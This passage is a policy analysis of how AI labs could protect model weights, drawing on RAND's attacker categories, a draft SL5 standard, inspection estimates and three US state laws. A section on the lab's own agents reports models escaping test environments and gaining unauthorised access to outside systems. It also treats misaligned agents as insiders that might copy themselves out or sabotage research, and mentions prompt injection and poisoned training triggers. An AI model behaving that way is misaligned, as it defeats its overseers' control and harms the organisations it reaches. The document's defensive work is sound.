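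The claim of protection is more tentative at the highest security level, SL5. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

### The threat model for SL5

Much of the later work concerns SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It had about 40 people in May 2025, according to *Security* (2025), a talk by one of its leaders, and about 100 on its technical side alone by March 2026. MATS, an AI safety research programme, reports that the team is building prototypes of SL5 data centres with leading labs.

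*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, includes the task force's threat model. Contributors to the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5, with the same 1,000 people and $1 billion. The draft adds a situation, a list of targets and a wider set of aims:

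- **Situation:** the main case is a lab that is close to automating AI research completely. Its best model is then worth more for the research it does inside the company than for serving customers, so rival states have strong reasons to steal it or to stop the lab from having it.
- **Targets:** these include the weights, research and software that would help someone build a similar model, data going into the model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's outputs, which an attacker could use to imitate it.
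- **Aims:** the attacker may want to alter or disable these assets as well as copy them.
- **Routes:** the attacker may use insiders, suppliers, physical intrusion, networks, signals that equipment gives off by accident, or inputs designed to mislead an AI system.

These additions affect what a lab has to build. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on the US government's standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Which parts of that standard apply depends on whether the lab is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and stolen research. A lab could not determine this from a description of only the attacker's resources.

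RAND also extended its own work in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which applies the five categories to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It reprints the 2024 attacker definitions word for word but lists 44 attack techniques, six of them new. Its experts thought several routes, such as former employees and exposed passwords, looked feasible even for amateurs. An employee can give away an idea in a short conversation, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. A limit on how much data can leave the building would therefore protect weights but do little for ideas, so a lab needs separate threat statements for the two.

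### RAND's categories beside the NRC's clause

The NRC's public clause covers both amateurs and well-funded teams. RAND's scale separates them and gives figures for the attacker's labour, time and money. It also specifies what a government adds, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The NRC's restricted documents may contain similar details, but RAND published its own for anyone to use or criticise. Publishing the scale reveals little about any particular lab, whereas a lab would reveal more by announcing which category it could defeat.

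The scale still leaves a lab with a lot to decide. The category definitions do not specify techniques. The 38 scored techniques help, but RAND assumes that capable states have others unknown to security experts. The scale also does not identify suppliers. An OC4 operation has more than an 80 percent chance of making some progress through a company's services and equipment, but a lab may buy chips, cloud computing, software and building maintenance from hundreds of firms, and it has to work out for itself which of them could give an attacker a way to the weights.

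Testing is harder still. A lab could imitate an OC3 gang fairly well by hiring ten good testers for several months, but no lab can hire the 1,000 people with secret expertise and decades of accumulated access that a realistic OC5 test would need. RAND recommends attack testing from SL2 upwards but does not say how testers should imitate a state.

OC3 also groups criminal gangs with insiders, because RAND judged that robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. But the two behave very differently, since a gang has to break in, while a senior researcher already has access and has to get the weights out. A lab would do better to describe them in separate fields.

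### States as the expected thieves

The NRC's exemption for attacks by an "enemy of the United States" means that nuclear licensees do not have to defend against some attacks a foreign government might carry out. An AI lab that adopted the same exemption would leave out its most likely serious attacker, a foreign government.

The difference comes partly from what the attacker gains. A government that copied a model's weights could run the model itself, and the lab might never find out, whereas sabotaging a reactor would bring it no useful property and might start a war. Spying of this kind is also routine in peacetime. RAND cites press reports that American agencies alone carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

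A lab still needs some limit on what it must defeat alone. The IAEA's method, which makes the government mainly responsible above a stated level of capability, works better here than an exemption based on who the attacker is. Based on RAND's figures, the limit could go between OC4 and OC5. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a lab should expect to face one without special help. They run only a handful of OC5 operations, and probably no private company can match the state resources behind those.

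For the most advanced labs, that limit may be too low. OC5 operations are rare because states reserve them for their highest priorities, and a model that could automate AI research might become one. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, thinks a "Manhattan Project" for AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable rival with its own AI project, such as China. A lab in that position would have to plan for OC5 and ask for government help early. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private background checks can ever be good enough at that level. RAND also doubts that existing rules for critical infrastructure would be enough, citing an American intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt such infrastructure.

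### The lab's own agents

Nuclear plants have no equivalent of an AI agent that works inside the company, writes code and has its own passwords. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

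Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. They expect many defences against states to work against such a model too, but leave measures specific to it for later versions.

An AI agent fits badly into RAND's scale because RAND assumes that an insider has good access but much less expertise than a professional gang. An agent could have an employee's access and a professional's skill, and many copies of it could work all night. The background checks and interviews that labs use to screen people would be useless for screening it.

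An outsider might also direct the agent by hiding instructions in a document that it reads. RAND estimated that even amateurs have a 20 to 40 percent chance of getting a model to run harmful code this way at an average company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an attacker might poison training data so that a certain trigger later makes the model leak secrets. The lab may not be able to tell at first whether an outsider is directing the agent, but either way it has to stop the agent from reaching the same files.

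### A sample threat statement

The statement below describes an attacker trying to steal weights from a lab that has chosen OC4 as its limit. The labour, time and budget come from RAND's definition of OC4, and the rest is invented for illustration. An assumption is "checkable" if an inspector or tester could find out whether the lab's defence copes with it, even if nobody can confirm that it is true of real attackers.

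| Field | Assumption | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Copy all of a named model's weights out of the lab before anyone stops it | Yes. Testers try to take out a dummy file of the same size |
| Labour | The work of 100 specialists, whether people or AI agents do it | No. Test teams are much smaller, and nobody has a reliable way to convert agents into specialists |
| Time | One year, with repeated attempts | Yes. A small team can keep trying all year |
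| Budget | $10 million for this operation, on top of tools the attacker already has | No. Testers could spend the money but would not have the tools |
| Unknown flaws | The attacker can take over any one commercial program or device the lab uses | Yes. Testers pick one, and the lab gives them control of it |
| Stolen access | The attacker has one ordinary employee's laptop and working account | Yes. The lab supplies both |
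| Insiders | One researcher helps knowingly, and others may help without realising it | Yes. A researcher plays the part |
| Suppliers | The attacker can tamper with one delivery or update from any supplier on an attached list | Yes. Testers send a harmless altered update |
| State powers | The attacker can intercept traffic outside the lab's buildings and force companies in its own country to help | No. Private testers have no such powers |
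| Physical access | The attacker can enter an office secretly and plant a device, but does not use armed force | Yes. Testers try it |
| The lab's agents | One internal agent, with its normal permissions, tries to copy the weights | Yes. The lab tells an agent to try |
| Expiry | The statement lapses after six months | Yes. An inspector reads the date |

Several of the tests give testers something a real attacker would have to work for. A private team probably can't find an unknown flaw in a well-made firewall as reliably as an intelligence agency can. But if the lab gives the team control of the firewall, the team can find out what an agency could do next. This lets the team imitate a state with few resources, and it makes the supplier and insider fields testable too.

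Every field that testers cannot check concerns the attacker's strength, which is also what RAND adds to the NRC's clause. A lab could pass every test in the table and still be breached by 100 specialists who thought of an attack its testers did not. The agent test also has a weakness, because an agent told to steal may behave differently from one that decides to.

Leaving armed force out of the sample is a policy choice to rely on the police and the government to deal with that risk. RAND estimated that an OC4 operation would have a 20 to 40 percent chance of succeeding with an armed break-in. Including a knowing insider is easier to justify, since RAND put the chance of successful bribery at 60 to 80 percent.

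### A rule for revising it

The IAEA's suggested review every 12 to 18 months is too slow for this statement, given how quickly Britain's cybersecurity agency saw attacks change in 2026. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also expects AI models to make less well-resourced attackers increasingly capable. A workable rule might be:

1. The statement expires after six months, and letting it lapse counts as a deficiency at the next inspection.
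2. The lab reviews it within 30 days if a known attack exceeds any field, or if testers with new AI tools do in a week what took them a month in the last test.
3. The lab also reviews it before using or releasing a model that is clearly better at hacking than earlier ones.
4. Each change records the old assumption, the new one and the reason.

Third, a lab that measures the hacking skills of its own models can foresee some of the improvement in attackers' abilities before the public can use those models. Nuclear regulators have never had this advantage, and have to wait for incidents or intelligence reports to learn that attackers have improved.

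RAND marked seven of the 38 techniques on its list as likely to change very quickly, and these are the ones to look at first. They are deceiving staff, guessing passwords and all five techniques specific to AI. RAND did not mark the search for unknown software flaws, which looks like a mistake now that AI agents can search code cheaply and continuously.

Some defences take years to prepare, so they can't follow a six-month cycle. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on these defences, which include buildings and hardware, because a lab can't add them quickly. A lab should design them for the strongest attacker it may face during their lifetime, even if that is OC5, and use the regular reviews to adjust software, monitoring and staff access.

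### Are the numbers too precise?

A critic could fairly object that nobody knows whether a state's standard operation involves 100 people and $10 million. The figures are suspiciously round, and RAND's own account gives reasons to doubt them. Its experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Most commented on fewer than half of the techniques, and the published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not true averages. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

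The budget figures are especially doubtful. A state that has already paid for a hacking tool can reuse it for very little money, so it may get far more out of a $10 million operation than a newcomer would.

RAND replies that stating the assumed capabilities lets readers adjust them. Suppose a government warns a lab that a foreign agency has had 300 people working for two years to steal the lab's weights. The lab can see that this exceeds the labour and time assumed in its statement, and can work out which defences relied on those assumptions. If the statement had been only "a cyber attack", the warning would not have contradicted it, and nobody would have had a clear reason to act.

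That is a good answer for planning, because a designer has to assume some attacker and an explicit guess is easier to correct than a hidden one. But the answer does little to justify a lab advertising itself as "SL4" as though that proved it would defeat an OC4 attack, and RAND says that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Correcting the guess also requires better evidence, and most evidence about state attackers is secret. Unless governments share some of it with labs, the figures for OC4 and OC5 are likely to stay where RAND put them in 2024.

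## Choosing assets, controls and inspections for an AI lab

Once an AI lab has described its attacker, it must decide which systems to protect, how to protect them and how outsiders should check the protections. The NRC went through the same steps for power plants. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, two data centres and two offices. It sells access to one leading model over the internet, and the model's weights take up 2 terabytes. The lab assumes the attacker described in the sample threat statement.

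The lab and its figures are invented, and the conclusions about it are inferences. Methods and numbers from published work are cited.

### Which systems are critical

Under a broad test, modelled on the wording of the NRC's 2009 rule, a system is critical if it is associated with the model weights. Under a narrow test, it is critical only if compromising it directly exposes the weights, which here means that the system handles them in readable form.

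| System | Broad test | Narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage, including backups | Critical | Critical |
| Training cluster, which produces the weights | Critical | Critical |
| Serving cluster, which loads the weights to answer customers | Critical | Critical |
| Weight access system, which decides who and what may read the weights | Critical | Not critical |
| Identity system, which checks logins | Critical | Not critical |
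| Code repositories | Critical | Not critical |
| Build tools, which turn code into the programs the clusters run | Critical | Not critical |
| Researchers' laptops | Critical | Not critical, unless one holds a copy |
| Internal AI agents | Critical | Critical only if they can read the weights |
| Suppliers' equipment and remote connections | Mostly critical | Critical only where the equipment handles the weights |
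| Payroll | Not critical | Not critical |

The broad test misses few assets, but it produces the kind of long list that led to the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2014 petition. An AI lab's list would include every researcher's laptop along with the systems that store model weights, with no indication of which matters more.

More seriously, the narrow test leaves the code repository and the build tools unprotected. An attacker could add a few lines to a program in the repository and let the build tools send it to the serving cluster. The cluster is allowed to read the weights, so the altered program could copy them out.

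A better test is whether the assumed attacker could use a system to get a complete copy of the weights out of the lab. This test includes the access system, the identity system and the build tools, and it excludes payroll unless payroll offers a route to one of them. Laptops need only moderate protection, because under the threat statement the attacker already has one. The lab would do better to make sure that an attacker with one laptop still can't get the weights out. The NRC left unclear how far a licensee should follow indirect routes to an asset, but a lab with a stated attacker can stop at the routes that attacker could use.

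Thiergart and colleagues combine a broad and a narrow scope in their draft SL5 standard. Systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train and run the model, go into "Weight Enclaves", which may run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Other research systems go into a larger network around the enclaves. That network has no outside connection either, but its rules on code are looser. A lab that adopts this design should treat its code-signing system as critical, because anyone who controls it can get a program into an enclave.

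The lab can also shorten the list by changing its systems. RAND points out that people use weights often but seldom need to read all of them freely. The lab could let researchers run experiments through an interface that returns results but cannot return the weights. An attacker could then no longer reach the weights directly from a researcher's machine.

The list depends on the harm the lab wants to prevent as well as on the attacker. If the lab also wanted to prevent sabotage, it would have to add the systems that collect and filter training data, since an attacker could poison the model through them without accessing the weights.

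### Limiting how fast data can leave

A physical limit on outgoing data could protect weights whatever the lab's software does, much as a mechanical relief valve protects a cylinder at a fuel plant. Thiergart and colleagues want such a limit at the edge of each enclave, so that it holds even if other defences fail. The time needed to copy 2 terabytes depends on the limit:

| Outgoing rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
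|---|---|
| 1.25 gigabytes per second, a fast data centre link | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
| 0.1 megabytes per second | 231 days |

At the slowest rate, the lab would have months to notice a theft. But the limit would also apply to the lab's own work. Under the draft standard, each enclave must fit in one building, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible, and list the problem as an open question.

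The limit is harder still to apply when the lab serves customers. If its model produces a million tokens (short pieces of text) per second at about four bytes each, the answers alone come to 4 megabytes per second. An attacker who replaced all of that traffic with weights could send them all out in less than six days. That would be easy to notice, but an attacker who replaced only a tenth of the traffic would still finish in 58 days. The limit therefore helps much more with a model that the lab uses only internally.

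### The weight access system under a control catalogue

The weight access system lists the people and programs that may read the weights and issues them temporary keys. Under a control catalogue, the lab would work through the controls one at a time, following the same steps a nuclear licensee follows for a control room workstation. For the control that limits users to the access they need, it might find that 120 accounts can read the weights but only 15 need to. It would remove access for the other 105, record its reasons and repeat the review every quarter.

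The draft SL5 standard would fit easily into this process because it is a set of additions to the same federal catalogue that the NRC adapted for nuclear plants. Thiergart and colleagues chose that catalogue because high-security organisations already use it and a list of additions makes the new requirements easy to see. One addition is dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a critical operation on the most sensitive models. A lab would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

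The starting baseline matters too, and the NRC chose the one for high-impact systems. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), which covers models that classify or forecast, assumes an organisation has rated its AI systems as moderate impact and applied the moderate baseline. The moderate baseline may suit a bank's fraud detector, but it would be a weak starting point for protecting model weights that a foreign government wants.

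The argument for a catalogue is that most of the controls a lab needs are not new. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that the important controls for advanced AI include access controls, layered defences, penetration testing and continuous monitoring, all of which are basic to any cybersecurity programme. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are large AI developers that would presumably prefer familiar requirements. The argument is still sound for the access system, because it is ordinary software.

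It is less sound for the chips and the AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues report that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop an attacker from extracting data by combining operations that are each authorised. A catalogue could require such a mechanism, but the lab might not be able to buy one. Meserole accepts that models fail in unpredictable ways that traditional security was not designed to handle. For higher-risk uses, Meserole describes one precaution, which is never to let a single agent have private data, untrusted material and a way to communicate with the outside at the same time. The lab could add this precaution to its catalogue, and an inspector could check it by looking at the agents' permissions.

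### The same system under a consequence-based rule

Under a consequence-based rule, the lab would start by defining the harm as a complete copy of the weights leaving its control. Unlike a radiation dose, this harm does not vary by degree, and the lab cannot recall the copy. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

The lab would then work out how an attacker could use the access system to cause that harm. The attacker might add an account to the list, turn off the requirement for a second approver, steal a key already in use, or block the alert that a new grant should trigger. From this analysis the lab could set two requirements:

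- No single person, account or AI agent can obtain a readable copy of the complete weights.
- Staff discover and cancel an improper grant before a complete copy could leave.

For the second requirement, staff have 23 days if outgoing traffic is limited to 1 megabyte per second, but only 27 minutes if the link is fast and unrestricted. A weekly review of the access list would be useless in the second case.

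| What an inspector wants to know | Under the catalogue | Under the consequence-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights? | Compare the access list with people's jobs | Give a tester an ordinary account and see whether the tester can reach a dummy file |
| Does the second approval work? | Confirm that the setting is on and sample past approvals | Give a tester one administrator's account and see whether the tester can get round it |
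| Would staff notice a bad grant? | Confirm that logs exist and that somebody reviews them | Make a bad grant without warning and time the response |
| Did the lab overlook a route? | Check the routes that the catalogue happens to cover | Check the lab's analysis, and let testers look for others |

The consequence-based rule gives better evidence about theft, but it depends on the lab's analysis. If the lab forgot that a contractor stores old backups, the access system could pass every test while a copy of the weights sat unprotected in another building. The catalogue's controls on backups would lead someone to check for such copies. This lab could sensibly combine attack tests for the systems on a route to the weights with a short catalogue for everything else. The NRC's record does not show how well this would work, because its cyber attack tests are voluntary.

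### Isolation and change

A nuclear plant's data diodes let readings out and block incoming commands. A lab mainly has to stop weights from getting out, so the same arrangement would leave the route for theft open. A lab could reverse the diode to let training data in and nothing out, but then it couldn't send answers to customers.

RAND notes that commercial models usually have to be online at all times, which limits how far a lab can isolate them. The hypothetical lab could put a separate server between its customers and the serving cluster and pass only text between them. This would block many ordinary attacks, but strangers would still be sending inputs to the machines that hold the weights, whereas no nuclear licensee has to let the public send instructions to a reactor's control system.

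The other large difference is the rate of change. Inspectors told the NRC's auditors that most plants' cybersecurity programmes had changed little since 2021, whereas an AI lab may rebuild important systems several times a year. Suppose a critical system has a 1 percent chance of a major change each month at a plant and a 10 percent chance at the lab. The table shows how many systems would have had no major change since the inspection.

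| Time since the inspection | Plant | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 97% | 73% |
| 1 year | 89% | 28% |
| 3 years | 70% | 2% |

On these assumptions, 70 percent of a plant's systems stay unchanged over the NRC's new three-year interval between inspections. The lab would need an inspection about every three and a half months to match that.

If the lab makes 300 smaller changes a day to its critical systems and has to evaluate each one beforehand, as a licensee does, ten-minute written evaluations would take 50 hours a day. The lab would have to automate most of the checking, for example by having its build tools reject any program that has not passed its tests. An inspector could then submit an unsigned program to see whether the tools block it, which is quicker than reading thousands of evaluations.

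Frequent change also has advantages. The lab can install a security update the same day, while a licensee may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Attack tests are easier too, because a lab has no running reactor to disturb. Testers can try to reach a dummy file on the lab's real systems with little risk beyond an interruption in service.

### How many inspectors labs would need

Estimating the inspection work requires several assumptions, most of which are guesses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives a rough number of labs. It lists twelve companies with published policies on severe AI risks, and eleven of those policies cover the security of model weights.

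| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labs | 12 | METR's list |
| Data centres per lab | 2 | Invented |
| Critical systems per lab | 40 | Invented |
| Visits to each lab per year | 4 | Inferred from the invented rate of change |
| Systems examined per visit | 10 | Chosen to find most serious problems |
| Inspectors' hours per system | 23 | The NRC's 70 hours for three systems |
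| Separate visit to each data centre | 70 hours a year | Borrowed from the length of an NRC inspection |
| Direct inspection hours per inspector | 600 a year | Invented; the rest goes on preparation, reports and training |

The sample of ten is based on the chance of picking a faulty system. If four of the 40 systems have a serious fault and inspectors choose at random, examining three gives them a 28 percent chance of including at least one faulty system, and examining ten gives them a 70 percent chance. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing well, but they might still miss the fault in a system they examine.

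The 48 lab visits would take 11,200 hours a year and the 24 data centre visits another 1,680. The total, 12,880 hours, would require about 22 full-time inspectors. Twelve labs would need nearly ten times as many direct inspection hours as all the operating American plants get under the NRC's 2026 schedule. If only four of the twelve companies had models worth this much protection, the work would fall to about 4,300 hours and require seven inspectors.

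Visits on a fixed schedule may not be the best use of those hours. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, extra reviews after a major change or incident, and continuous automated checks of whatever changes fastest. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and would expire when those conditions are no longer met.

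For the twelve labs, two full visits a year, four 70-hour reviews after major changes and the same data centre visits would take 10,640 hours, the work of about 18 inspectors. This would save only a sixth of the work, and the automated checks would cost extra to build. The main benefit is that inspectors would arrive soon after a risky change instead of up to three months later.

Even a well-staffed programme would for now have to rely partly on what a lab chose to show its inspectors. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and think the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

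### What three state laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) are similar laws on advanced AI. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
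|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a safety framework | In force | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Attacker | "Internal or external parties" | Same | Same |
| Assets | Unreleased model weights | Same | Same |
| Required test of security | None | None | None |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

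All three laws require a developer to publish a framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. The clause mentions insiders, unlike the NRC's three words on cyber attack. But it doesn't specify any attacker's skill, time or budget, so a framework designed to stop an amateur and one designed to stop a foreign intelligence agency could both satisfy it.

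The clause mentions only weights, so a lab would have to infer that it should also describe how it protects its access system and build tools. None of the laws defines "unreleased", either. The word most naturally covers any weights that the developer has not published, including those behind a paid service. But a developer might argue that a model on sale to the public has been released, which would leave out the weights that most need protection.

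None of the laws requires a test in which someone tries to steal the weights. Developers have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but the third parties could test only what the model can do.

#### The Illinois audit

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent of the annual audit in California or New York law. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material the audit reasonably requires, but may insist that the auditor read it on site and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material deviations. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the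 report.

The audit covers compliance with the law's framework section, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so it resembles an NRC inspection against a site's cybersecurity plan. But the NRC approves each plan first, whereas no Illinois agency has to approve a framework. If the hypothetical lab promised only "appropriate access controls", an auditor could do little more than confirm that the lab had access controls. The auditor could check a sample of access grants if the lab had promised that two people would approve every grant of access to its weights.

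The penalties encourage developers to choose the vaguer promise, because a framework that commits them to little is harder to violate. A developer that breaks its own framework faces up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue. New York's law partly counters the incentive to be vague by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail".

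Auditors may also lack the right skills. The Illinois law requires them to be competent and to have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models, but does not mention computer security experts. The NRC found that it needed outside specialists even for equipment that changes slowly. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino recommend that the federal government accredit auditors of AI developers and speed up technical standards for high-security data centres. They also judge that most leading AI companies are vulnerable to capable states and criminals. If they are right, auditors will need to recognise weak security even when a framework describes it confidently.

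#### Reporting a theft

All three laws count the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency copied the hypothetical lab's weights, the lab would not have to report the theft under these provisions unless someone was later hurt or killed. By then the report would be too late to help other labs fix the same weakness. The NRC's notification rule also covers attacks that could have caused harm but did not.

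New York could fix some of these problems without another law. The RAISE Act lets a new state office write rules to carry it out and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could require each framework to state which attacker the developer plans for, which systems the developer treats as critical and when those systems were last tested. It is less clear that the office could require a developer to defeat a particular attacker, because the powers the law spells out concern disclosure.
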